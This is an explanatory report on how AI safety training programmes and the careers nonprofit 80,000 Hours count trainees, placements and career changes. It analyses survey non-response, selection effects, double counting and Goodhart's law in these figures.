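# Counting people trained and career changes as measures of AI safety field-building

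## What is being counted, and why?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, in the worst case human extinction. Field-building is work meant to enlarge or strengthen that field, such as courses, fellowships and career advice, rather than the research itself. Field-building organisations describe their results largely by counting people, for example how many took a course, how many alumni now have jobs in AI safety, or how many changed career after talking to an adviser. Measures like these are headcount measures, and a common one is the placement rate, the share of a programme's alumni in roles it counts as AI safety work.

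### The programmes

Introductory courses have the most participants. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, each lasting 25 to 40 hours. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. According to its *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken its courses.

Bootcamps teach technical skills full-time to small groups. ARENA, a five-week course in London, covers the machine learning that safety researchers use, including how to examine a neural network's inner workings and test a language model for dangerous abilities. ARENA (2026) reports that its May and June 2026 round drew 571 applications and that 26 people finished.

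Participants in a mentored research fellowship work on a project under an established researcher. MATS, based in Berkeley and London, pays its fellows a stipend for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research and lets some stay on for another 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's round as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS (2026) had 527 alumni when it invited applications for the following autumn. SPAR, a research programme run by the field-building organisation Kairos, has larger rounds. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos (2026) expects to accept well over 500 of them.

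Career advice has no cohort of graduates to count. The best-known provider, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, publishes guides, runs a job board, and holds one-to-one calls with people who apply for them. It set out to count changes of career plan, which for some years it weighted by their estimated impact. It has also used the number of calls with applicants above a quality bar as an early indicator.

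The same person can go through several of these programmes. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's 2026 round, eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship, and ARENA brought in a speaker from MATS to talk about careers. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS, and then finds a job may appear in all three organisations' alumni totals. Adding up the totals therefore overstates how many people the programmes have trained, and adding up placements likewise overstates how many people have found jobs.

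### The size of the field and the money

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. In September 2025, the organisations known to work on it had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400. These numbers exclude academics and others who do safety research outside safety organisations, and they depend on guesses about what fraction of the staff at broader institutes works on AI safety. BlueDot Impact says on its website that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, which is a looser category.

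The training programmes are big compared with either figure. Research fellowships alone will probably train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, perhaps twice the total staff of the known organisations a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because some of those fellowships are part-time and some fellows will do several, but it suggests that the field can't absorb everyone it trains unless it grows very fast.

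The field may grow very fast because its funding is rising quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed a combined $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that covers eleven funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many of them are guesses. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, a large donor adviser, is double what its website showed for the first half of the year. The totals also count some money twice, because a grant from a large funder to a smaller one appears again when the smaller one passes it on.

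It is harder to say how much of this goes to training people, because Coefficient Giving's total doesn't separate field-building from research. Two recipients give an idea of the scale. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, though that also pays for biosecurity courses and grants to individuals. Kairos announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285, less than a fiftieth as much. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to twelve by the time of the announcement, and wants eighteen by the end of the year.

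### From a course to a lower risk

Funders pay for courses as a means of lowering the risk from advanced AI. The reasoning is that a programme reaches people and trains some of them, some of those trained get jobs in AI safety, and the research they do there lowers the risk. Most of these steps produce something a programme can count.

| Step | What programmes count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Applications | SPAR: 6,000 in one round |
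| People trained | Participants who finish | ARENA: 26 in one round |
| People placed | Alumni in safety jobs; career changes | Kairos: about 80 people in full-time roles |
| Research done | Publications and citations | MATS: over 215 publications |
| Risk reduced | Nothing | None |

Headcount measures cover only the first three rows. A few programmes also report publications and citations, which are one step further along but count documents rather than people. There is no count for the last row.

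The chain is a simplification. Many useful alumni never do research themselves but manage researchers, start organisations, work in government or run further training programmes. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's largest shortage had become generalists of this kind. For these generalists, the fourth step would be something like "useful work done", which is harder to count than papers.

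Each step also needs an assumption that the previous count can't support. Going from training to placement assumes that the training helped. Going from placement to research assumes that the new employee does good work and that the employer wouldn't have had the same work from somebody else. The last step is the most contested, since people in the field disagree about which research helps. One commenter on Kairos's announcement suggested that training more safety researchers could even make matters worse, if better safety work lets AI companies move faster. Another commenter, who runs a university AI safety group, replied that safety is so much more neglected than capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) that training one researcher of each kind would still probably be worth it. The first commenter was not persuaded, and asked what happens if progress already takes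 nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and a programme trains equal numbers of both. A placement count can't settle this disagreement, because it would be the same whichever of them is right.

### Who uses the counts

Applicants are the first audience for these figures. On their front pages, MATS tells prospective fellows that 75% of alumni who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety, and BlueDot Impact tells prospective students that 25% of graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months. To someone deciding whether to leave a job or postpone a degree, these figures read as a rough forecast of their own chances.

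Funders see the published figures and much more. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, Coefficient Giving's staff mention their access to private information about grantees and their impact. A published count may therefore not be what won a grant. When Kairos announced its $50 million, the outcome it published was that about 80 people were in full-time roles, a figure from what it called a shallow retrospective. Its staff had gone through the programmes' historical data, used an AI agent to search for people now working in AI safety, and checked each one by hand. How much that number influenced the funder is not public.

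Programme staff use counts to guide their decisions. ARENA judges each round against four criteria: finding strong participants, raising their skills, connecting them to other people in the field, and speeding their move into safety careers. Most of its evidence comes from surveys at the start and end of the course. Participants in 2026 rated their own competence in testing language models 3.7 out of 10 on arrival and 7.3 at the end. Kairos changed its strategy to spend more on students, partly because it now expects its most promising participants to have an impact sooner. It once estimated that this would take one to three years, which it worried was too slow if powerful AI arrived soon, and now estimates five to nine months.

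All three groups rely on counts mainly because the outcomes they care about take too long to observe. Nobody can observe a reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next year or two, and research takes a while to appear and longer to judge. A new job is visible within months, often on a public profile. Funders have the same difficulty measuring their own work. Coefficient Giving says its goal is to make progress on problems, not to move money, but it also treats the dollars it commits as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding.

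### What a count can hide

Three ideas from programme evaluation recur in arguments about these figures.

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 of them take safety jobs. If 60 of those 80 would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added 20 people to the field, although its placement rate is 80%. The fellowship may also have helped some of the 60 start sooner. This speed-up is a real benefit, but a smaller one than adding a whole career.

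A programme's effect has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. ARENA asked its participants how long they would have taken to learn the material alone, and the average answer was about 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. One participant thought the time saved was irrelevant, because the course had provided the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. Without ARENA, that person may never have learned it, and an average of estimated weeks doesn't capture this.

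A selection effect is a good outcome that comes from whom a programme admitted and not from what it did for them. ARENA gives a clear case in its own report. At the end of the 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, and all six had their offers before the course began. ARENA states this openly. Had it published only "six of 26 placed", a reader would naturally have credited the course with jobs that it can't have produced. (It may still have made those six better at them.)

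Impact is heavy-tailed when a few people account for most of the total value. Suppose ten alumni work in safety jobs, and nine each do one unit of good while the tenth does 91. If one of them leaves, the count falls from ten to nine, but the total good falls by either 1% or 91%, depending on who left. Kairos says it assumes heavy-tailed returns to talent, and its estimate of five to nine months covers only the participants it considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of those in SPAR. If the assumption holds, a headcount is a poor guide to total impact even if everyone counted is there because of the programme. The assumption is plausible, but Kairos offers no measurement of how heavy the tail is.

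### Goodhart's law

When people are rewarded for raising a measure, it tends to stop tracking what it was meant to represent. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. People often invoke it against any measure they distrust, which confuses two different ways a measure can fail.

A measure can be an imperfect proxy from the start. The placement rate would not measure the quality of alumni's research even if no programme had ever tried to raise the rate. An evaluator who knows roughly how far a measure is from what it stands for can correct for the difference.

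In its strict sense, Goodhart's law applies only when people change their behavior in response to a measure. A fellowship whose next grant depended on its placement rate might start to prefer applicants who already had job offers, or broaden its definition of a safety job to cover more of its alumni. Its placement rate would then rise while its contribution stayed flat or shrank. A correction for this effect worked out last year will be wrong this year, because the gap between the rate and the contribution widens as the reward grows. Recent grants are large enough to make this a concern, but a large reward is evidence only of a motive. ARENA's six early job offers would look the same in the data whether it picked those people to improve its figures or, as its published criteria suggest, because they were able and likely to work on safety. To tell which, one would need to know how admissions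 changed as the reward grew.

Critics make three objections to headcount measures. The first is that programmes claim credit for what would have happened anyway, because the participants would have entered the field without help or somebody equally good would have taken the job. This can be true even if a programme's staff ignore their placement rate. The second is that the counts favour people who are easy to place over people who would gain more from a place. This is mainly a claim about behaviour, so it needs evidence that programmes select people differently because of what they report. The third is that counting people rewards volume over research quality. This could be true of the measure, which leaves out quality, or of programmes' behaviour, because those rewarded for their headcount may come to neglect quality too.

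## What do the published placement figures show?

The placement rates that AI safety programmes publish range from under a quarter of participants to nine in ten. The highest is from LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London in which teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor. LASR Labs reports in its call for applications for January 2027 that 90% of past participants have gone on to work in AI safety or security. *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a fundraising appeal from the end of 2025, gives a rate of 70% for Talos Network's European fellowship in AI governance. Fellows spend eight weeks in a reading group and a week in Brussels, and the strongest go on to paid six-month placements at think tanks and public bodies.

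MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact publish rates too, for different groups of people and different kinds of success.

| Programme | Latest figure | People it covers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% (2026) | Alumni of previous rounds, number not given | Has gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS | 75% (2026) | Alumni who took part before 2026 | Now works in AI safety |
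| Talos Network | 70%, or 58 of 83 (late 2025) | Alumni from 2022 to 2025 | Moved into a role contributing directly to AI policy and safety |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% (2026) | Graduates, number not given | "Impactful" role within six months |
| ARENA | 23%, or 6 of 26 (June 2026) | Everyone who finished the latest round | Confirmed full-time safety job starting within four months |

ARENA's figure is the best documented, because all 26 people answered its survey. LASR Labs, Talos and BlueDot don't give a method or a response rate for their figures.

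BlueDot's 25% is the hardest to interpret. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, more than twice the estimated staff of all known AI safety organisations in 2025, so either "impactful" includes many jobs elsewhere or the 25% describes only some of the graduates. BlueDot said in a job advert from early 2025 that about 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained, or 20%, were in "high-impact jobs". Its results may have improved since then, or it may have changed what it counts.

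Talos gives its numerator and denominator, but the denominator may be incomplete. In the same appeal, Talos mentions an alumni network of over 100 people, so at least 17 of them are missing from the 83. They may be recent graduates who haven't had time to find a job. If they belong in the denominator and none of them has found a suitable role, the rate drops below 58%. Talos planned for a lower rate, about half, in a funding proposal written when it had 66 graduates. It aimed to have more than 400 graduates by 2030 and to have moved more than 200 people into AI policy careers.

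LASR Labs gave the same 90% figure in an earlier call for applications, from before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. LASR's rounds have 12 to 16 participants, so one person changing jobs moves a round's rate by six to eight percentage points.

### Who answers

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the 72, 56 people (78%) were working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That included 35 people with jobs or internships and 21 doing research independently. One respondent worked on capabilities. A little over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. (By coincidence, 78% is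 also the share who thought that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't exist without MATS, which is a separate question.)

The survey has no information on the other 85 alumni. The rate for all 157 could be anywhere from 36% (56 people), if none of those 85 worked on alignment, to 90% (141 people), if all of them did.

The same calculation works for any survey. If a share *r* of alumni reply, and a share *p* of those who reply have safety jobs, the true rate lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The range is as wide as the share who didn't reply, 1 − *r*, so a programme can't narrow it by asking better questions. It needs either more replies or another source of information about the people who didn't reply.

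The true rate for MATS probably lies between the ends of the range. If alumni who did not respond were half as likely as those who did to be working on alignment, the overall rate would be about 57%, still a majority but noticeably lower than the rate among respondents.

Non-response probably pushes the published rate up, because people who have left a field have little reason to fill in a survey about it. An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, treats its results as an upper bound for this reason. The bound isn't strict, since some successful researchers are too busy to reply. The analysis is also a poor source for the rate because its figures conflict. Its text says that between 50% and a little over 80% of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but its table shows at least 83% for every cohort.

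A programme can avoid surveys by looking up its past participants, as Kairos did for its retrospective. The largest such attempt is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, published after the MATS survey. Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, Talos and the Cambridge-based ERA. He found that about 80% were still working in AI safety.

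This method misses everyone who doesn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay found 218 people from MATS, which had trained more than twice as many by early 2026. People who have moved on to unrelated work may well drop a three-month fellowship from their profiles, which would inflate the rate much as a survey does. The dataset also includes some people who were still on a fellowship and so were bound to be in AI safety.

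Clay noted that his 80% was close to MATS's own figure. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a third of his profiles belong to people from MATS, so the two figures partly describe the same group, and because both methods are likely to miss people who left.

### What counts as a safety role

The MATS figure for 2024 falls from 78% to 49% if independent research doesn't count. Independent researchers have no employer and often live on short grants. Some later start an organisation or get hired by one to continue their work. Others do independent research while they look for a job. One respondent to the MATS survey had been applying for safety positions for years and found it too stressful to depend on short-term grants. Another was a postdoctoral researcher in an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. Respondents chose their own category, so two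 people in the same position could easily choose differently.

The placement rate is uncertain both because some alumni did not respond and because it depends on what counts as a placement. If only jobs and internships count, the rate for all 157 people could be anywhere from 22% to 76%.

Jobs at AI companies are more divisive, because these companies build the systems that safety researchers worry about. Programmes generally count a place on a company's safety team as a success. LASR Labs, for example, lists alumni on the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. In the call for its ninth round, MATS reported over 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. MATS gave only one total for all these employers, so readers can't exclude the alumni at companies.

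Work at these companies outside the safety teams is harder to classify. MATS named three alumni who had described themselves as working on capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third was at a start-up incubator working on companies meant to improve AI safety. MATS originally listed five people, but corrected the report to remove two who hadn't completed the programme in the period it covered. Two of the other three answered too late to be included in the statistics, so the published share for capabilities is 1.4%, or one person in 72. Including them would have roughly tripled that share.

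Clay estimated that about 30 of the people in his dataset, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. The reader who asked for this estimate thought the breakdown was critical to judging whether a fellowship does good on balance. That seems right, because someone who believes that capabilities work raises the risk should count those people against the fellowship, and a placement rate at best leaves them out.

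Clay used AI tools to extract information from the profiles, then made a quick judgement about each person without a formal definition of safety work. He called the 80% figure directional and said he might do a more rigorous analysis later. Two readers were surprised the share was so high, and one asked how he had measured it.

Further training can also count as a placement. LASR Labs says that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in PhD programmes, but it's unclear whether the 90% includes them. In its earlier call, it said that "many more" had continued with their supervisors, which suggests they were not part of the 90%. If so, they made up at most a tenth of alumni, which is only a handful of people.

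Talos's placement rate is especially hard to interpret because Talos pays for some of the jobs its fellows take. It asks donors for €20,000 to fund each six-month junior placement. If fellows on these placements count as having moved into AI policy, Talos can raise its placement rate by raising more money. Talos doesn't state in its appeal whether the 58 people include any of these fellows. It cites one piece of evidence from employers, a 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours in which AI safety organisations ranked Talos second among sources of AI policy talent.

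Definitions also differ for jobs that overlap with other fields. One ARENA participant planned to work where AI safety meets biosecurity, and ARENA recorded them as not pursuing a role in AI safety. BlueDot, which teaches biosecurity, would presumably have counted the same job as impactful.

Even a single programme's definition can change over time. In 2024 MATS asked its alumni whether they worked on AI alignment or on control, meaning methods for limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it had bad goals. Its recent figures are for "AI safety/security", a wider category. The similar rates of 78% in 2024, 80% in 2025 and 75% in 2026 may therefore not measure the same thing.

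### When the programme asks

ARENA got a 100% response rate by surveying participants on the last day of the course, but most of them hadn't had time to find a job. Of the 26 participants, six had confirmed positions, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply later, and one had other plans. ARENA published all five categories. A programme that wanted a better headline figure could have used the same answers to report, accurately, that 46% had a job or were being considered for one, that 77% had a job or were looking for one, or that 96% were pursuing a career in AI safety.

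Waiting longer before following up gives people time to find work but makes them harder to reach. About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS found that 61% of the fellows were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. The 61% is well below the 78% from the alumni survey, although one might expect fellows whom MATS had kept on for longer to do better than alumni in general. The survey included people who had finished as much as two years earlier, and its figure wasn't limited to full-time work. Counting part-time and loosely related work raises the extension's rate to 83%.

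MATS usually leaves its newest alumni out of its placement rate. Its ninth-round call gave 80% for people who had graduated before 2025, and the current 75% leaves out anyone who took part in 2026. The cutoff is sensible because recent graduates have had little time to find work, but it is easy to omit when repeating the figure. In its call for summer 2026, MATS wrote that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, without stating a cutoff. A reader would naturally multiply the two and get about 357 people, but that calculation is wrong if the 80% still covered only those who had graduated before 2025.

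The rate may have fallen from 80% to 75% because the newer figure includes 2025 participants, who had had less time to find work. Jobs may also have become harder to get as the number of fellows grew, or people from earlier rounds may have left the field. The overall rate isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a separate rate for each round, measured at the same interval after it ended, would help a lot.

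Placement figures also depend on their wording. MATS reports where alumni work now, while LASR Labs reports the share who "have gone on to work" in the field. If nine out of ten alumni take a safety job and three of them leave within two years, the LASR Labs wording still gives 90%, but the MATS wording gives 60%. Counting only current jobs can lower the figure more for older programmes, because more of their alumni have had time to leave. Clay listed retention after one, two and three years among the questions that someone could answer with his data.

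### People who attend several programmes

Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was studying and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done others both before and after. The true share is probably higher, since Clay thought people were much less likely to list the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

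About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of those from MATS, and Clay suggested that ERA might be a feeder for the other programmes. He found it surprising, and not very efficient, that more than a tenth of all fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One reader disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is a way of paying for a career change and providing a mentor, it makes sense that some people need three months and others six.

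A placement rate depends partly on how a programme counts alumni who are on a second fellowship when it checks. If a further fellowship counts as working in AI safety, the first programme records a success before the person has found a job. This rule would raise ERA's rate far more than MATS's, so a comparison between the two would partly reflect how many of their alumni were still in training.

When someone attends two programmes and then finds a job, both programmes can count it. Clay found 13 people who had moved between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 who had moved between ERA and GovAI, a research organisation that runs a fellowship in AI governance. Double counting distorts cost comparisons. If a funder divides each programme's budget by its placements, a programme that took someone with earlier training gets the same credit as one that took someone with none.

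### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist examined how 17 programmes report their results. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. The 17 programmes included all five in the table above, as well as AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows programme. She used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the programme's live page. Few programmes followed what she considered basic practice.

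| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with people who didn't take part, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The audit's list includes both Kairos and SPAR, which Kairos runs, so the 17 aren't entirely separate. It also covers only what programmes make public. Even so, the counts fit the figures above. Without a response rate, nobody outside the programme can work out a range like the one for MATS. A programme that hasn't chosen its measure in advance can pick whichever true percentage looks best. The lack of comparison groups is the most serious gap, because without them there is no way to tell a programme's effect from its choice of applicants.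 The auditor proposed using applicants who had narrowly missed a place as the comparison group.

She also found organisations that gave different figures in different places, which she attributed to updates rather than bad faith. ARENA's latest report has a harmless example, where the summary lists 30 offers but a later passage lists 35 people selected.

Her most pointed claim was that programmes with more money disclose less. AI Safety Camp runs on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It was the only programme of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least favourable estimate. She contrasted it with BlueDot, which has raised tens of millions of dollars and publishes its 25% figure without defining it or explaining the method. Similarly, the high rates from LASR Labs and Talos appeared only in recruitment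 posts and a donation appeal, while MATS and ARENA published full reports with lower figures and some discussion of their limitations.

A member of MATS's staff replied that this was a selection effect. He believed AI Safety Camp had commissioned an assessment because it had struggled to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. He added that MATS had the most money of the programmes in the audit and still tried to share a lot of data. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

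The first part of this reply explains the pattern more than it refutes it. If programmes commission outside assessments mainly when they need to persuade funders, then more money does lead to less disclosure, though not because programmes are hiding anything. MATS is a better objection because it is rich and publishes more than most programmes. The claim rests on a few contrasting examples, and the audit doesn't include a calculation relating the budgets of all 17 programmes to what they disclose.

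The private evaluations matter more because they may answer questions that the published figures don't. The MATS employee thought that a funder's own evaluation might be better than an independent one, because few outside evaluators have the detailed knowledge of AI safety research needed to judge this work. Others objected that choosing between grants is a different job from measuring what a programme caused, and that people who know AI safety well aren't necessarily good at evaluation. The employee agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but expected such a team to be hard to hire. For now, applicants have only the published figures, and other programmes can't learn from the private evaluations.

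One programme, ML4Good, responded soon after the audit appeared by publishing an impact assessment it had already written for a funding application. ML4Good runs short training courses in AI safety and wasn't among the 17. According to its staff, the assessment includes the response rate for the alumni survey, an attempt to estimate results for those who didn't reply, the full cost of each outcome, and caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent out the survey, but not before it ran the courses. It had no comparison group, but said it would aim to have one for its next round.

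## How did 80,000 Hours weight career changes, and why did it stop?

A placement rate counts every alumnus equally, whether they go on to lead a research team or leave a junior post after a year. From 2015 to 2019, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours tried to account for such differences by scoring each career change for its impact and adding up the scores. It published the scores, much of the reasoning behind them and a long list of its mistakes.

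The scores covered more than AI safety. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The career changes it counted included moves into government, charities, and well-paid jobs that people took so they could donate. By 2017, however, technical AI safety was 80,000 Hours' largest focus.

### What counted as a career change

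80,000 Hours called its unit the significant plan change. Under the original definition, a person had made one if their confidence in pursuing some career path, cause or next step had moved by at least 20%, they attributed the shift to 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible story about how 80,000 Hours had caused it. A student who went from 70% to 40% sure of becoming a doctor would have qualified if the other two conditions were also met.

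By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours had counted 107 plan changes. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* estimated that these would redirect at least 85 years of work over the following four years. The organisation had used 13 years of labour and £147,000, which would have paid for about five more years. The redirected work was nearly five times this total, so 80,000 Hours reasoned that it would break even if that work became about 20% more valuable. If half of the work would have moved anyway, the improvement needed is about 40%.

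80,000 Hours replaced the definition in 2015, explaining in *New definition of a significant plan change* that a 20% shift was hard to measure and didn't match what people ordinarily mean by changing their plans. Someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same career technically qualified, although staff never counted such cases. The old definition also didn't separate what caused a change from what people credited for it.

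Under the new definition, someone had to tell 80,000 Hours that it had led them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Settling on a path after having no idea what to do | Feeling more confident in a decision already made |
| Planning to enter politics instead of academia | Considering a new option and rejecting it |
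| Moving from mathematics to economics within academia | Doing an internship in another area, then returning to the original plan |
| Keeping the same career but giving away an extra 10% of income | Changing one's mind about the most pressing cause, but not one's job or donations |

The new definition was easier to apply because 80,000 Hours could count a plan change without first judging whether it was an improvement or whether another group would have caused it anyway. 80,000 Hours planned to count changes every month and address those questions every year or two, when it estimated the value of an average change. It would multiply the count by that value to get its total impact.

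This works only if the average value of a plan change stays steady between estimates. Within months, 80,000 Hours had widened its definition of a plan change twice. In September 2015 it decided to count a change of degree course, reasoning that this affects the rest of a person's life, and in October it lowered the threshold for donations from 20% of income to 10%. Both revisions probably let in smaller changes than those it was already counting.

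### Why the raw total misled

80,000 Hours set a target in May 2015 of 50 plan changes a month by October 2016. It recorded over 200 in October 2016, but by then it had stopped relying on the raw total. It had begun rating plan changes in October 2015, to make it harder to grow by adding lots of small ones (80,000 Hours, 2016).

Each week, staff checked new reports against the definition and rated them 0.1, 1 or 10 for additional impact, often after contacting the person for more information. The sum of the ratings was the number of impact-adjusted significant plan changes, or IASPC.

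In random samples of 30 changes from 2016, ten of the changes rated 0.1 were plans to build skills in the corporate sector, with little evidence that the person would later work on a problem 80,000 Hours considered important. Another was a teacher's plan to promote effective altruism. The largest group among those rated 1 was seven people who had pledged to give 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. The 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 included 16 moves to effective altruism organisations and two into AI safety research.

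The ratings greatly affected how fast 80,000 Hours seemed to be growing. The table uses figures from 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plan changes | 245 | 1,465 | 498% |
| Impact-adjusted total (IASPC) | 263 | 922 | 251% |
| Plan changes rated 10 | 11 | 19 | 73% |

More than half of the plan changes in 2016 were rated 0.1, but they accounted for only 9% of the points, so weighting corrected much of the exaggeration in the raw total. Most of the remaining growth, however, came from changes rated 1, and the number of the most valuable changes grew much more slowly than the impact-adjusted total.

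### The target for 2017

80,000 Hours was recording about 150 points a month at the end of 2016, and it aimed to reach 450 a month by the end of 2017. It had also decided to concentrate on changes rated 10, because their number had grown so slowly, and this conflicted with the points target.

People took about two years on average to get from joining the newsletter to making a change rated 10, so most of 80,000 Hours' work towards such changes in 2017 would produce them only after the deadline. Changes rated 1 were much quicker to produce. In 2016 the organisation had given a workshop to over 2,000 people, and it reported that about 10% of them already counted as an IASPC. It thought that hiring ten people to give the workshop full-time would be a solid way to expand. 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Our mistakes* that the projects it had listed for 2017 were better suited to producing changes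 rated 1.

Staff also came to believe that some changes rated 10 were worth about 100 times as much as those rated 1, so the total undervalued the work they most wanted to do. In February 2017 they stopped giving workshops and moved to one-to-one advice. In June they dropped the target of tripling the impact-adjusted total and aimed instead for 40 changes rated 10 over the year; they recorded 50. The impact-adjusted total grew by only 31%, so they would have fallen far short of the original target.

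The measure conflicted with its purpose, but this is a weak example of Goodhart's law because staff gave up the target when they saw what meeting it would take. 80,000 Hours thought it had lost several months of effectiveness by improving its career guide and general-interest material when it could have started earlier on specialist articles for people likely to make large changes.

### Weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000

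80,000 Hours responded by splitting the top category into ratings of 10, 100 and 1,000. In 2018 it stopped tracking changes rated 0.1 because they made up so little of its impact. In an appendix to its review of that year, it described what each rating meant and how much money it was worth.

| Rating | Typical change | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or switching degree subject | $10,000 to $100,000 |
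| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours | $1 million to $10 million |
| 1,000 | Similar to a change rated 100, but with about ten times the impact | $10 million to $100 million |

80,000 Hours gave a dollar value only for changes rated 100, and the other rows scale that value up or down. The value is roughly how much a donor would have to give to a fund for work on the long-term future to cause an equally valuable outcome. Lower ratings often represented a chance of a higher one. Someone with about a 10% chance of succeeding in a role rated 100 would get a 10, and someone with a 10% chance of making a change rated 10 would get a 1.

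80,000 Hours rated each career change roughly in proportion to the probability that the person wouldn't have made it without 80,000 Hours, multiplied by the extra value of the new career over the old one. For the most valuable changes, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and asked donors and relevant organisations to estimate the increase in impact. When someone entered AI safety research, for example, they asked a couple of researchers in the field to guess the newcomer's potential.

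One published case study describes Michael Page, a lawyer who was giving most of his income to charity. In 2016 he said that without 80,000 Hours there was a 75% chance he would still be in law in order to donate, and a 50% chance he would still be doing so five years later. He later worked on AI policy at OpenAI and at a think tank. According to 80,000 Hours (2019), he estimated that its advice had brought him into this kind of work an expected two years sooner. A headcount would record this speed-up as one changed career.

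80,000 Hours got the dollar values by asking donors and researchers, who typically valued getting someone into a role rated 100 several years sooner at between $1 million and $3 million. It warned of significant reasons why this method could overstate its impact. The bottom of the scale can be loosely checked, because 80,000 Hours originally tried to make a change rated 1 equal to one additional median pledge to Giving What We Can. In 2016 Giving What We Can valued 115 pledges that 80,000 Hours had caused at about £5 million, or £43,000 each. This average is within the range for a rating of 1, but a few large donors could raise it well above the median.

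The ranges are too wide for most decisions. In 2018, 80,000 Hours spent $1.4 million and recorded 1,713 points, which would be worth between $17 million and $171 million at these values. If that range is even roughly right, the organisation was worth funding, but nobody could use the range to choose between two programmes when one is three times as good as the other.

The ratings were also hard for outsiders to interpret. In the comments on *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a reader asked how a change rated 1,000 differed from one rated 1, and guessed that the higher rating might describe a top mathematician who had been working on nothing and moved into AI safety.

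Even a perfect estimate of *p* × *v* would not have solved the problem of shared credit. In an example 80,000 Hours invented, Sally makes a change worth 50 units after one group helps her for 49 hours and another for one hour. If she needed both groups, each can claim all 50 units, but if either would have been enough, neither can claim any. 80,000 Hours said it had looked at other ways of sharing credit and found major complications or drawbacks in each.

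### What the 2018 total was made of

In 2018 80,000 Hours recorded 535 positive plan changes.

| Rating | Plan changes | Share of changes | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 91% | 487 | 26% |
| 10 | 38 | 7% | 380 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 54% |
| Total | 535 | 100% | 1,867 | 100% |

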